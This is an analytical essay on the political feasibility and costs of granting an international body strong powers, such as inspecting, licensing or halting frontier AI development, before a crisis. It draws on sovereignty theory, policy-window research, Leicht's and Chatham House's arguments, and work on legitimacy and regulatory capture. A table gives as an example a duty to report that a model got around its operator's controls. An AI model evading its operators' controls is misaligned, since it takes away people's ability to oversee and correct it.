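# Granting strong international powers over AI before a crisis: political feasibility and costs

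## What strong powers over AI are and why their timing is disputed

A body with strong international powers over artificial intelligence (AI) would have the legal authority, on behalf of many states, to inspect, license or halt AI development, or to penalise those who break the rules. Proposals for such powers focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. No worldwide body holds these powers today. Governments meet to discuss AI, commission scientific reports and compare testing methods, but each state has final authority over the laboratories and data centres on its territory.

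The dispute is about when to change that, if at all. Before a disaster, governments have little pressing reason to give up control of a technology that promises wealth and military strength, and they know little about which rules would work. They may be far more willing after a disaster, but by then the harm could be beyond repair. Some of the people who worry most about advanced AI think the first serious failure could kill everyone or leave humans permanently unable to control the systems they had built.

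### A ladder of powers

"International AI governance" can mean anything from a conference to a worldwide ban, so it helps to rank the possible powers from least to most demanding for states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives examples of most of the powers in the more demanding half. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits who may have nuclear weapons. Several of the examples involve a training run, the computation, often lasting months, that a developer uses to produce a new model.

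| Power | What the body may do | Example for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Bring governments together to talk | A yearly conference on AI |
| Advise | Assess the evidence and publish findings | A scientific panel's report on AI risks |
| Set standards | Recommend a common way of doing something | Shared methods for testing what a model can do |
| Require incident reports | Oblige developers or states to disclose failures | A duty to report that a model got around its operator's controls |
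| Inspect | Go in and check | An audit of a data centre's chips against its declared use |
| License | Make permission a condition of going ahead | Approval before a large training run, or before a model's release |
| Halt | Order work to stop | A stop to a training run that its developer never declared |
| Penalise | Impose a cost for breaking the rules | Sanctions on a laboratory, or loss of access to advanced chips |

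Inspection is the threshold for strong powers. A duty to report incidents is a borderline case because it may be legally binding, but the developer still decides what counts as an incident and how to describe it. An inspector can check the developer's account. Voluntary incident sharing is weaker still, comparable to standards, and recent diplomacy has gone about that far. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists incident sharing among the subjects that leaders discussed at the summit France hosted in 2026.

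Strong powers over AI already exist within individual countries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, and it can recall such a device or withdraw its authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines whether anyone outside six oversight arrangements has enough authority to "correct, constrain, or halt" the AI system, and rates the FDA's accountability as strong. The comparison with frontier models is limited, because most of the devices are narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers can still judge, and none uses generative AI. But it does show that what is new in the international proposals is who would hold the powers.

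A body can also hold one of the upper powers without the others. In Belfield's scheme, national regulators would approve training runs and stop those that broke the rules. An international agency would monitor the regulators and, as a late step, carry out trial inspections of data centres, but it would not license models. States without a certified national regime could not import advanced chips, so a state could lose access to them because of the agency's findings.

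### What a state gives up

Political scientists call what a state gives up by accepting outside authority a sovereignty cost. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the most quoted definition in 2000. In their definition, as quoted in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway 2008), these costs range from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues" through the loss of authority over a whole area of decisions to deeper encroachments on the state. Hathaway finds this too broad because, read literally, it would assign a sovereignty cost to any treaty that changes what a state does. The narrower meaning, which Hathaway describes as more widely accepted, is a loss of autonomy through outside intervention in who makes domestic decisions. Under this meaning, an agreement that gives no authority to an international institution has little or no sovereignty cost, and the costs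 arise mainly when states delegate authority.

Hathaway also argues that states consent to delegation, often to achieve goals that none of them could achieve alone, so it should not be counted as a pure loss.

For AI, even the narrower meaning is incomplete, because a government that admits inspectors may still make all its own decisions and yet lose a secret or its lead over a rival. A definition for AI should include any freedom of decision, secrecy or advantage that a state loses by accepting an outside authority.

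On that definition, the drawbacks increase sharply once the powers include inspection, because inspectors would need to see sensitive information. The most sensitive item is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces; anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels drawn up by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Giving more people access to the weights creates more ways for them to leak. Inspectors could also learn a developer's methods and when its next system is due from its training runs. By counting and locating chips, they could learn how much computing capacity a country has, some of which may serve the armed forces.

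The size of the jump depends on the design of the inspection. One method that Belfield describes sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is working on, so a state would give up fairly little secrecy. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities requires much closer access, perhaps to its weights.

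Belfield argues that inspection is practical because frontier AI depends on huge, visible data centres. Regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, and many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three firms, whereas each controlled good in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that the case would weaken if developers no longer needed such concentrated hardware, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread over many sites.

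Access that a company offers is different from a power to inspect. In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that no frontier company own or govern the evaluators, that no payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators disclose what access they had. These conditions are demanding, but evaluators who enter on a company's invitation have no legal right to stay, and no state gives up anything when they arrive.

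### Obligation, precision and delegation

Two bodies on the same rung can still differ greatly in strength. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, separate three features of international rules, each of which can be high or low whatever the level of the others:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states.
- Precision is how exactly the rule fixes what they must do.
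- Delegation is how far states have given third parties the authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and possibly to make further rules.

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is binding and precise, and it delegates substantial authority.

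Delegation is the feature that matters most for the ladder. Abbott and colleagues grade the delegation of rule-making and implementation from a forum for negotiations, through recommendations and monitoring with publicity, to binding regulations with centralised enforcement. Just below the top are binding regulations from which a state may opt out. An AI agency with that sort of licensing power would appear strong, but any government could refuse to accept its regulations.

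The effect of precise wording in a treaty depends on whether an agency exists to apply it. A treaty might require advance notice of every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that by 2024 had become a common marker for extra scrutiny. That rule would be clear, but without an inspectorate each government would report on itself. If the treaty instead banned "unacceptably dangerous" training, the vague wording would give more power to an agency charged with interpreting it, or leave the decision to the states if there were no such agency. At the 1998 Rome conference on an international criminal court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each offence to avoid giving the court broad authority.

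Treaty obligations can also be weaker than they look. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a state ordered to halt AI development could respond by withdrawing.

### What today's international bodies may do

The three bodies that come up most often in discussions of worldwide AI governance all have relatively weak powers. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution from August 2025, established two of them and excludes military AI from their remits.

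The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and mainly produce one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can advise governments but not tell them what to do. According to the IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the Panel warned in its preliminary report in July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

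The resolution describes the second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as a platform for discussion that meets once a year for up to two days and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "red lines" among four priorities there, but the Dialogue has no mandate to impose any. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that his announcements included a child safety pledge, a fund and a network for building capacity. The co-chairs found agreement that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. They saw the UN's role as that of a "distinctive convening platform",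 according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly will then review its wider agreement on digital policy, and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is one level higher. Government institutes that test AI systems founded it in November 2024 and called themselves "technical organisations" in the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then named. The members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, which the UK government presented as a renewed focus on measurement. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according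 to the UK AI Security Institute (2026); China is not a member. They work towards common evaluation methods, and at their December meeting they reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing. The American member has promised to keep advocating for US interests in the Network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

None of the three appears to have any power to compel a company or a state. The closest thing to an exception is the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law across its member states, though most frontier developers are based elsewhere.

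Even the weakest international bodies have met resistance on grounds of sovereignty. The Inquirer reported that a US representative objected to the Scientific Panel, saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" and adding that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. Governments react to the authority they expect to lose as well as to what a mandate takes from them. Under Hathaway's narrower definition, an advisory panel takes no authority from anyone, so the objection is probably to what the Panel might become.

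### Two questions about timing

Arguments over early powers often confuse whether states would grant them before a crisis with whether it would be good if they did. Governments might refuse even if delay is reckless, so answering one question doesn't settle the other. Predicting whether states would agree requires evidence about how they have behaved and what they now want. Judging whether the powers would be good requires evidence about how institutions perform once they exist and how bad the disasters they might prevent would be.

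Still, the answers affect each other. To win signatures, negotiators may add opt-outs, exempt military projects or loosen definitions, and the resulting body may no longer be worth creating. Fewer states will also be willing to join a body that much of the world expects to be unfair.

The dispute over timing also depends on which powers are proposed. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an international AI agency now, started by a coalition of willing states if the United States and China hold back. The agency would maintain an evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments regulate, but it would not license every model. Someone could accept the paper's whole case for speed and still oppose early powers to inspect or halt AI development.

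Sceptics about feasibility hold that states give up authority over AI to an international body only after a shock. Some critics object that a body given strong powers early would lack legitimacy and come under the influence of the companies or states it was supposed to constrain. Others expect early rules to lock in mistakes and provoke a backlash that makes later governance harder. Defenders of early powers reply that states cannot wait for a catastrophe, because the first one may leave nobody able to learn from it. Another proposal is for states to agree on the powers now but activate them only when a predefined condition is met.

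## The view that states give up authority only after a shock

Some people who expect states to grant strong powers over AI only after a shock wish they were wrong. They want more international governance of AI but think its advocates are pursuing it the wrong way.

### Why a shock changes the bargain

Suppose a treaty let an agency delay a large training run by six months. The company that had planned the run would know roughly what the delay cost, and its government would worry that a rival might use the time to catch up. The delay would lower the chance of a disaster that might never have happened anyway. Experts would disagree about how much lower, and nobody could identify the people the delay had saved. The few who lose would therefore have good reason to lobby hard against such a treaty, while most of those who benefit would hardly notice.

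A small example came in June 2026, when US President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, but some technology companies had still reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period, according to *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House.

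A disaster would make the six-month delay politically risky to refuse, though accepting it would involve the same losses as before. There would be victims, and voters would ask their leaders what they were doing in response. Heads of government would take over decisions that officials might otherwise have debated for years. A ministry or company that could once have blocked an agreement in private would risk public blame for doing so. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a longer paper for the same institute, that crisis conditions "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution".

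### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists had a theory of such moments long before anyone applied it to AI. John Kingdon set it out in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Kingdon pictured three streams that flow largely independently of each other:

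- The problem stream contains the conditions that people have come to see as problems.
- The policy stream contains proposed solutions, many of which experts worked out years earlier.
- The politics stream contains the public mood and the willingness of those in office to act.

A policy window opens when someone can join the three streams of problems, policies and politics, and it usually closes before anyone uses it. On AI, the policy stream already contains many proposals for licensing and inspection, but governments disagree about the problem and the politics are mostly unfavourable.

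Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, explains that a policy window can open when an indicator such as the unemployment rate gets worse, or when a sudden "focusing event" pushes an issue to the top of the agenda. Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover a symbol that catches on or a politician's personal experience as well as a disaster. Birkland restricts the term to events with a definite time and place. A potential focusing event in this sense is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and the policy elite at the same time. The definition comes from Birkland's earlier research on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*.

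Such an event causes a short period of alarm. Advocates argue that the harm would have been smaller or avoided if governments had adopted their policy. Opponents try to delay, because the costs of reform become more obvious as the alarm fades.

The theory does not imply that states act only after a disaster, because Kingdon's indicators can open a policy window without one. A disaster also does not guarantee action. Focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but Birkland writes that "they do not by themselves create new politics and policies". Large events also become symbols that each side can interpret differently. One government might see an AI disaster as proof that the world needs inspectors, and another might conclude that it must build stronger systems before its rivals do.

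This view also risks circular reasoning. Birkland concedes that researchers can tell how "focal" an event was only by watching what followed. If a shock is whatever comes before a reform, the claim that reforms follow shocks can't be wrong, so a fair test has to define the shock in advance.

Kingdon's account also concerns a single national government. A treaty on frontier AI would need policy windows to open in Washington and Beijing at about the same time, with compatible proposals ready in both. That makes strong powers harder to obtain before a crisis, but also less certain after one.

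### The case against governance in advance

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, applies this thinking to AI most directly. His essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, published on the blog *Threading the Needle* on 31 March 2025, distinguishes "a priori" governance, which states create before anyone deploys very powerful AI, from "a posteriori" governance, which responds to what such systems have done. Leicht thinks incentives and timing make a priori governance "nearly impossible".

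Leicht's argument begins with the United States, where companies build most frontier models and which controls much of the supply chain for the chips. If American politicians wanted to change how companies develop AI, they could do so through state or federal law, without other countries' agreement. The United States also has no national standard to spread through international rules, which some people had hoped would be its reason for supporting them. It mostly wants things from other countries that are unrelated to AI safety, such as military bases, intelligence or help with export controls. American leaders accepted burdens in the twentieth century to build organisations such as NATO, but Leicht thinks they are no longer willing to, and he expects little beyond bargaining with one country at a time.

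He is more cautious about China, and says he is no expert on its internal politics. He claims that a Chinese-led proposal would fail without equally strong American backing. Other states would hesitate to join it, because Washington might respond by limiting their access to American chips and models.

Verification would also require both powers to give up some secrecy, even if inspectors never see a model's weights. China would have a further worry, since proper oversight of chips would expose smuggling. Leicht accepts that researchers have made real technical progress on verification, but says they have not made it trustworthy to governments that suspect each other of spying. The chip-checking method Belfield describes only partly solves this problem, because a suspicious government would still have to believe that the method reveals as little as its designers promise.

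Leicht is no more hopeful about middle powers, the states with diplomatic or technical weight that do not lead frontier AI. Britain started a series of AI safety summits but lost control of the agenda as more countries joined, and France then dropped the focus on safety. In 2025 he wrote that middle-power governments knew and cared less about AI than the American and Chinese governments they hoped to constrain, and had no leverage over them. Washington or Beijing might also read any attempt at restraint as a trick to let others catch up. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. States that need American models for this have a reason not to annoy the United States.

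Leicht's more original argument is that states can't agree on what to trade away if they disagree about how much AI matters. His evidence is the muted response to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for importing advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the European Union across tiers. He argues that their governments would have contested their placement if they had understood the stakes. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since the plan came from an outgoing administration and governments may have expected it not to last.

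Even a perfect compromise might not survive the negotiations, because a treaty takes years and governments may change their minds about AI more than once in that time. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which officials began as a technical law on consumer products. When AI became a matter of economic policy and security, ministers and heads of government took over. They had little reason to respect bargains struck under other priorities, and the law nearly collapsed. The same could happen to a treaty whose negotiators begin with deepfakes or copyright and end with weapons. But the AI Act did pass, and it bound 27 countries without an AI disaster. The example therefore shows that shifting perceptions seriously hinder an agreement but do not always prevent it, although those countries already had shared institutions that could make law, which the United States and China do not.

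Leicht concludes that international governance will be "narrow, transactional, and reactive". He lists four kinds of event that might bring it about:

- Criminals or terrorists use AI to develop a pathogen or carry out cyberattacks on a scale that threatens states.
- Dangerous systems spread to rogue actors.
- An AI arms race becomes too expensive for the countries that are winning it.
- Economic disruption leads to mass migration.

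He expects many small openings, each of which might produce an agreement on one problem, often at a last-minute summit where exhausted leaders settle the terms themselves. Many issues would never get an agreement. He does not think this is a good way to make policy, and warns that the peace settlement after the First World War came out of similar conditions. He advises having short, modular proposals ready for leaders to pick up.

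The third kind of event on his list is a bill that has become too large, not a disaster. Leicht's position is therefore milder than the claim that states give up authority only after a catastrophe. He thinks they need a sudden change in incentives, and a catastrophe is one possible cause.

### Chatham House's diagnosis

A year later, Wilkinson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and identified four barriers to binding agreement.

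The first obstacle is geopolitical deadlock. The United States can regulate its own industry if it chooses, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training methods. Each country sees AI as a contest it must not lose. Middle powers worry about being cut off from frontier technology, which makes them less willing to accept strict rules.

Weak international institutions make it harder to get states to give up authority before a shock. The UN generally cannot override its members, and because it seeks consensus, its agreements tend to go only as far as the least willing state will accept. The United States has withdrawn from the World Health Organization and from climate agreements. Few countries have copied the EU's approach to AI, although many observers expected them to.

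The third barrier is the gap in resources between companies and the public bodies that might oversee them. The paper compares the roughly €1 billion the EU allocated to implement and enforce its AI Act with an estimated $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. These sums cover very different things, but regulators do lack the staff and computers to test frontier models independently, and often must rely on what developers tell them.

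Finally, governments increasingly disagree about basic facts. Trust in scientific institutions and the media has fallen, and companies do most of the technical testing of their own models. If states cannot agree on what a model can do, they will struggle to agree on whether someone has broken a rule about it.

The paper's central claim, which it draws from this, is that rapid progress may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious. The paper states that it is not calling crises desirable, and adds that past crises have often produced governance but have not reliably produced good governance. It wants governments to prepare so that they are less likely to respond badly to a crisis.

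Preparation matters because a crisis would not remove all four barriers. It might change what Washington and Beijing want, but it wouldn't supply regulators with engineers, and it could deepen the disagreement over facts if each side blamed the other for the damage. Crises also rarely create new channels for joint action, though they speed up the use of existing ones. The paper therefore says that the results of a crisis depend on how leaders frame it, whether people accept the authority of those in charge, whether such channels already exist, and whether the main players' incentives stay aligned for long enough.

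The two analyses are not fully independent, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between two separate investigations. Wilkinson and colleagues cite Leicht on a related subject, and their account of American and Chinese incentives is close to his.

### What 2026 did to the argument

Leicht took a harder line in January 2026, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He saw no way that an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, and described the UN as powerless on any issue where a major power objects. He now accepted that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain had "real leverage" over AI development, but wrote that using it would wreck their own economies.

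That was before the main AI scare of the year, in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. None of the titles of Leicht's essays for *Threading the Needle* up to early June suggests a change of mind, and one essay from March attacks the idea of pausing AI. When 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, interviewed him in mid-2026, he talked mainly about how middle powers could secure access to frontier models. He suggested that they build data centres for the leading companies and ask in return for the same models that American customers get.

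The scare made agreement look more possible to some observers. In June, although no catastrophe had occurred, Chatham House saw "a rare window" for international policy, created by a visible threat, public outcry and companies willing to cooperate. But by the end of November, the opportunity had not led to an international body with strong powers.

It may have helped produce some smaller agreements between the United States and China. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.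 But one contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the start of joint institution-building a profound achievement. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press).

In November, Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026), while Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent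 says*, 2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

These agreements fit Leicht's forecast fairly well. They are narrow, the two powers made them directly with each other, and neither gave authority to anyone else. The promise about military decisions is a partial exception, because it is preventive and no AI disaster prompted it. But it limits their sovereignty very little, since nobody will inspect anything.

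Events that year weakened the idea that governments hold back because they underestimate AI. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues still called AI a peripheral concern for decision-makers. By November, the American president was calling it "super intelligence" and promising to let nobody stifle it. A government that comes to see AI as important may value its lead more and become less willing to accept inspections.

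### Unlikely, impossible and self-fulfilling

These arguments do not rule out an agreement without a crisis. Leicht writes "nearly impossible", and Wilkinson and colleagues write that international regimes have "rarely" come from foresight alone. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that states would agree to strong powers without a crisis, the chance of an agreement within ten years would be about 40 per cent. That figure is generous because it treats the years as independent, and an obstacle that blocks a treaty one year will probably still be there the next. But some obstacles are not permanent. Administrations change, and a better method of verification would require states to reveal less secret information.

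A political forecast can also affect its own outcome. If advocates decide that strong powers are out of reach, they stop asking for them, and politicians hear no demand. Officials who expect other governments to refuse have little reason to draft terms or pay for research on verification. When an opportunity does come, there may be nothing ready to propose. Before *Threading the Needle*, Leicht recognised this kind of effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, an essay about the habit of portraying AI's move into national security as inevitable.

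But this is a rather weak explanation of the present deadlock. Advocates have called for red lines at the UN and for an international ban on superintelligence, and the American government has still rejected global regulation. The self-fulfilling effect is probably stronger among middle powers and officials who are still undecided.

Leicht replies that asking uses up scarce resources. The AI safety movement has limited money and few skilled people, and he would rather use them to help middle powers defend themselves against AI misuse and avoid economic decline. The movement could also lose credibility, since a government may stop listening to advisers who want it to use its influence with Washington on a global cause. He also says that campaigners have made treaties harder to get by publicly announcing that they meant to constrain the United States from outside. In his view, foreign rules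 work best when mid-level officials settle them before political leaders take an interest.

The point about money and people is hard to dispute, although its force depends on how likely the alternatives are to succeed. The claim that campaigning has backfired is weaker. Leicht does not show what Washington would have done without the campaigns, and in 2025 he had attributed its reluctance to a much broader change in American foreign policy. If that change is the main cause, the campaigners probably made little difference. If they did harden American opinion, it is easier to change than his structural argument suggests, though it may be much easier to harden than to soften.

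Some kinds of work also use up more goodwill than others. A public campaign for a treaty uses up goodwill with governments that don't want one. Engineers looking for ways to check a data centre without exposing its secrets use up very little, and if they succeed, they remove one of the reasons states have for refusing a treaty.

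## The objection that early powers would lack legitimacy and be captured

Even if states agreed before a crisis to give an international body strong powers over AI, some critics would ask what entitled it to give orders and whose interests those orders would serve. An order to halt a training run, for example, could cost a company billions of dollars and delay useful products for people who had no say in the rule.

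### Consent, procedure and results

Legitimacy is the accepted right of a body to make binding decisions, and a signed treaty does not guarantee it. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. A body has input legitimacy when the people it governs consent to its rules or choose those who make them, and it gains output legitimacy by solving problems that its members share and cannot solve alone. Later scholars added fair procedure, such as publishing reasons and hearing objections. An independent central bank relies mostly on procedure and results, because voters do not choose its governors.

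In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane asked what legitimacy should mean for global institutions. They thought the consent of states was too weak a test on its own, because many governments do not represent their people and a poor country may sign a treaty only because staying out would do it too much harm. They considered full democracy too demanding a test because there is no worldwide electorate. They proposed that a global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, keep to its declared purposes and procedures, and provide benefits that states could not otherwise get. It should also disclose enough for outsiders to check and challenge what it does.

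An AI agency founded before any serious harm would struggle most to demonstrate its benefits, because nobody could show that a training run it halted would have ended in disaster. One founded after a disaster would also start without a record, but people would at least know what it was for.

An early body would therefore need more consent and fairer procedures, and both would be hard to get. At a summit in India in February 2026, a senior American official spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). An agency that these two states refused to join would have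 authority over little frontier AI. If they designed the agency to suit themselves, it would bind more than 180 other countries that had hardly any influence on its rules.

Exclusion could also weaken safety, because rules that seem unfair may do less to control the behaviour they target. Gomes argues that many poorer countries lack the hardware to train their own models and so depend on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and adapt. If an agency restricted those models without offering an alternative, users might turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised copies.

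Recent talks in the United States show how easily procedure can become unfair. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss how the government might review frontier models before launch. There was no plan to publish the details (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026), and smaller developers were unhappy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). Officials had an obvious reason to begin with the companies whose models they wanted to review, but smaller companies that may one day have to follow the same rules could not object to terms they had not seen.

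Better design would help with exclusion. Gomes proposes that regional bodies under organisations such as the African Union should check compliance and settle disputes, so that rich countries do not do all the verifying. A group of states could also jointly set the rules that security hardware on the chips enforces. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would limit a first treaty to preventing catastrophe and leave out constitutional and human rights values, on which governments disagree. Leaving out human rights might win more signatures, but it would be hard to reconcile with Buchanan and Keohane's standard if the agency ever had to act against people whose rights were at stake. Neither proposal can make a powerful state consent.

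Defenders of early powers can reply more convincingly that the present arrangement has even less legitimacy. Of the six oversight arrangements mentioned earlier, Rost rates frontier companies' voluntary commitments as failing on legitimacy. Each company decides which risks count, chooses the tests and judges whether it has passed. Rost rates the IAEA's nuclear inspections as adequate because states accept them by treaty in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. These are one analyst's judgements, and Rost offers the patterns in them only as hypotheses. Still, the comparison is a reply to anyone who thinks that doing nothing is neutral. It does not show that an early agency would have enough legitimacy for states to obey an order that required sacrifices.

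### How regulators come to serve the industry they regulate

Even a legitimate agency could end up serving the industry it regulates. In a classic 1971 paper, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

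Capture can happen because companies that each gain a lot from a rule have more reason to lobby than people who each lose a little. Imagine a rule that gives each of five companies an extra $1 billion and costs each of five billion people $2. The public loses $10 billion and the companies gain only $5 billion, but each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to get the rule, while nobody would spend an afternoon trying to save $2. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this tendency is stronger where technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than the regulator and a few firms have most of the resources. Frontier AI has all three features.

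The reliance on developers for information, which Wilkinson and colleagues count among the barriers to agreement, also makes capture easier. An inspector who had to ask a developer's engineers which tests made sense could come to see the problem as they did, even without a bribe.

Staffing also creates a risk of capture. People who can evaluate a frontier model can usually earn more by building one, and an official who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid antagonizing AI companies. Companies also want to hire people who know how the rules work. This movement between government and industry, known as the "revolving door", brings expertise into government as well as conflicts of interest.

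Licensing can also protect established companies from new ones. If a licence costs $20 million a year in testing, paperwork and security, a company with $50 billion in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up with 30 employees may have to close. A large developer could therefore welcome a strict rule. Other companies will want weak rules or many exemptions, an outcome the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive" capture. Strong early powers are the danger if companies mostly want strict rules that keep out competitors, but if they mostly want no rules, a captured agency will probably do too little.

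### Evidence from AI policy

Most experts in the main interview study feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. Only three interviewees discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of them said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered to new entrants when a single training run might cost a billion dollars.

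Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exert influence. Experts mentioned setting the agenda in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Setting the agenda included warning officials that regulation would let China win, and publishing voluntary safety policies that could become the model for law. Two experts independently cited Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

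The study is small, and its interviewers showed participants a list of possible channels, which may have encouraged them to mention some. It also describes a period when hardly any AI rules were in force. Nobody suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of regulatory institutions, but very little of that structure existed yet. An international agency with a board, a budget and licensing rules would give lobbyists new targets.

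Companies have since put much more money into politics. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the American watchdog group POGO. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), though it lobbies on much besides AI.

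Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and prominent people in the industry gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. These figures don't show how many decisions the money changed. The donors also don't all want the same thing. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

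Documentary evidence of corporate capture is mixed. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments that companies, universities and others sent to American agencies in 40 consultations on AI. Comments from universities, advocacy groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

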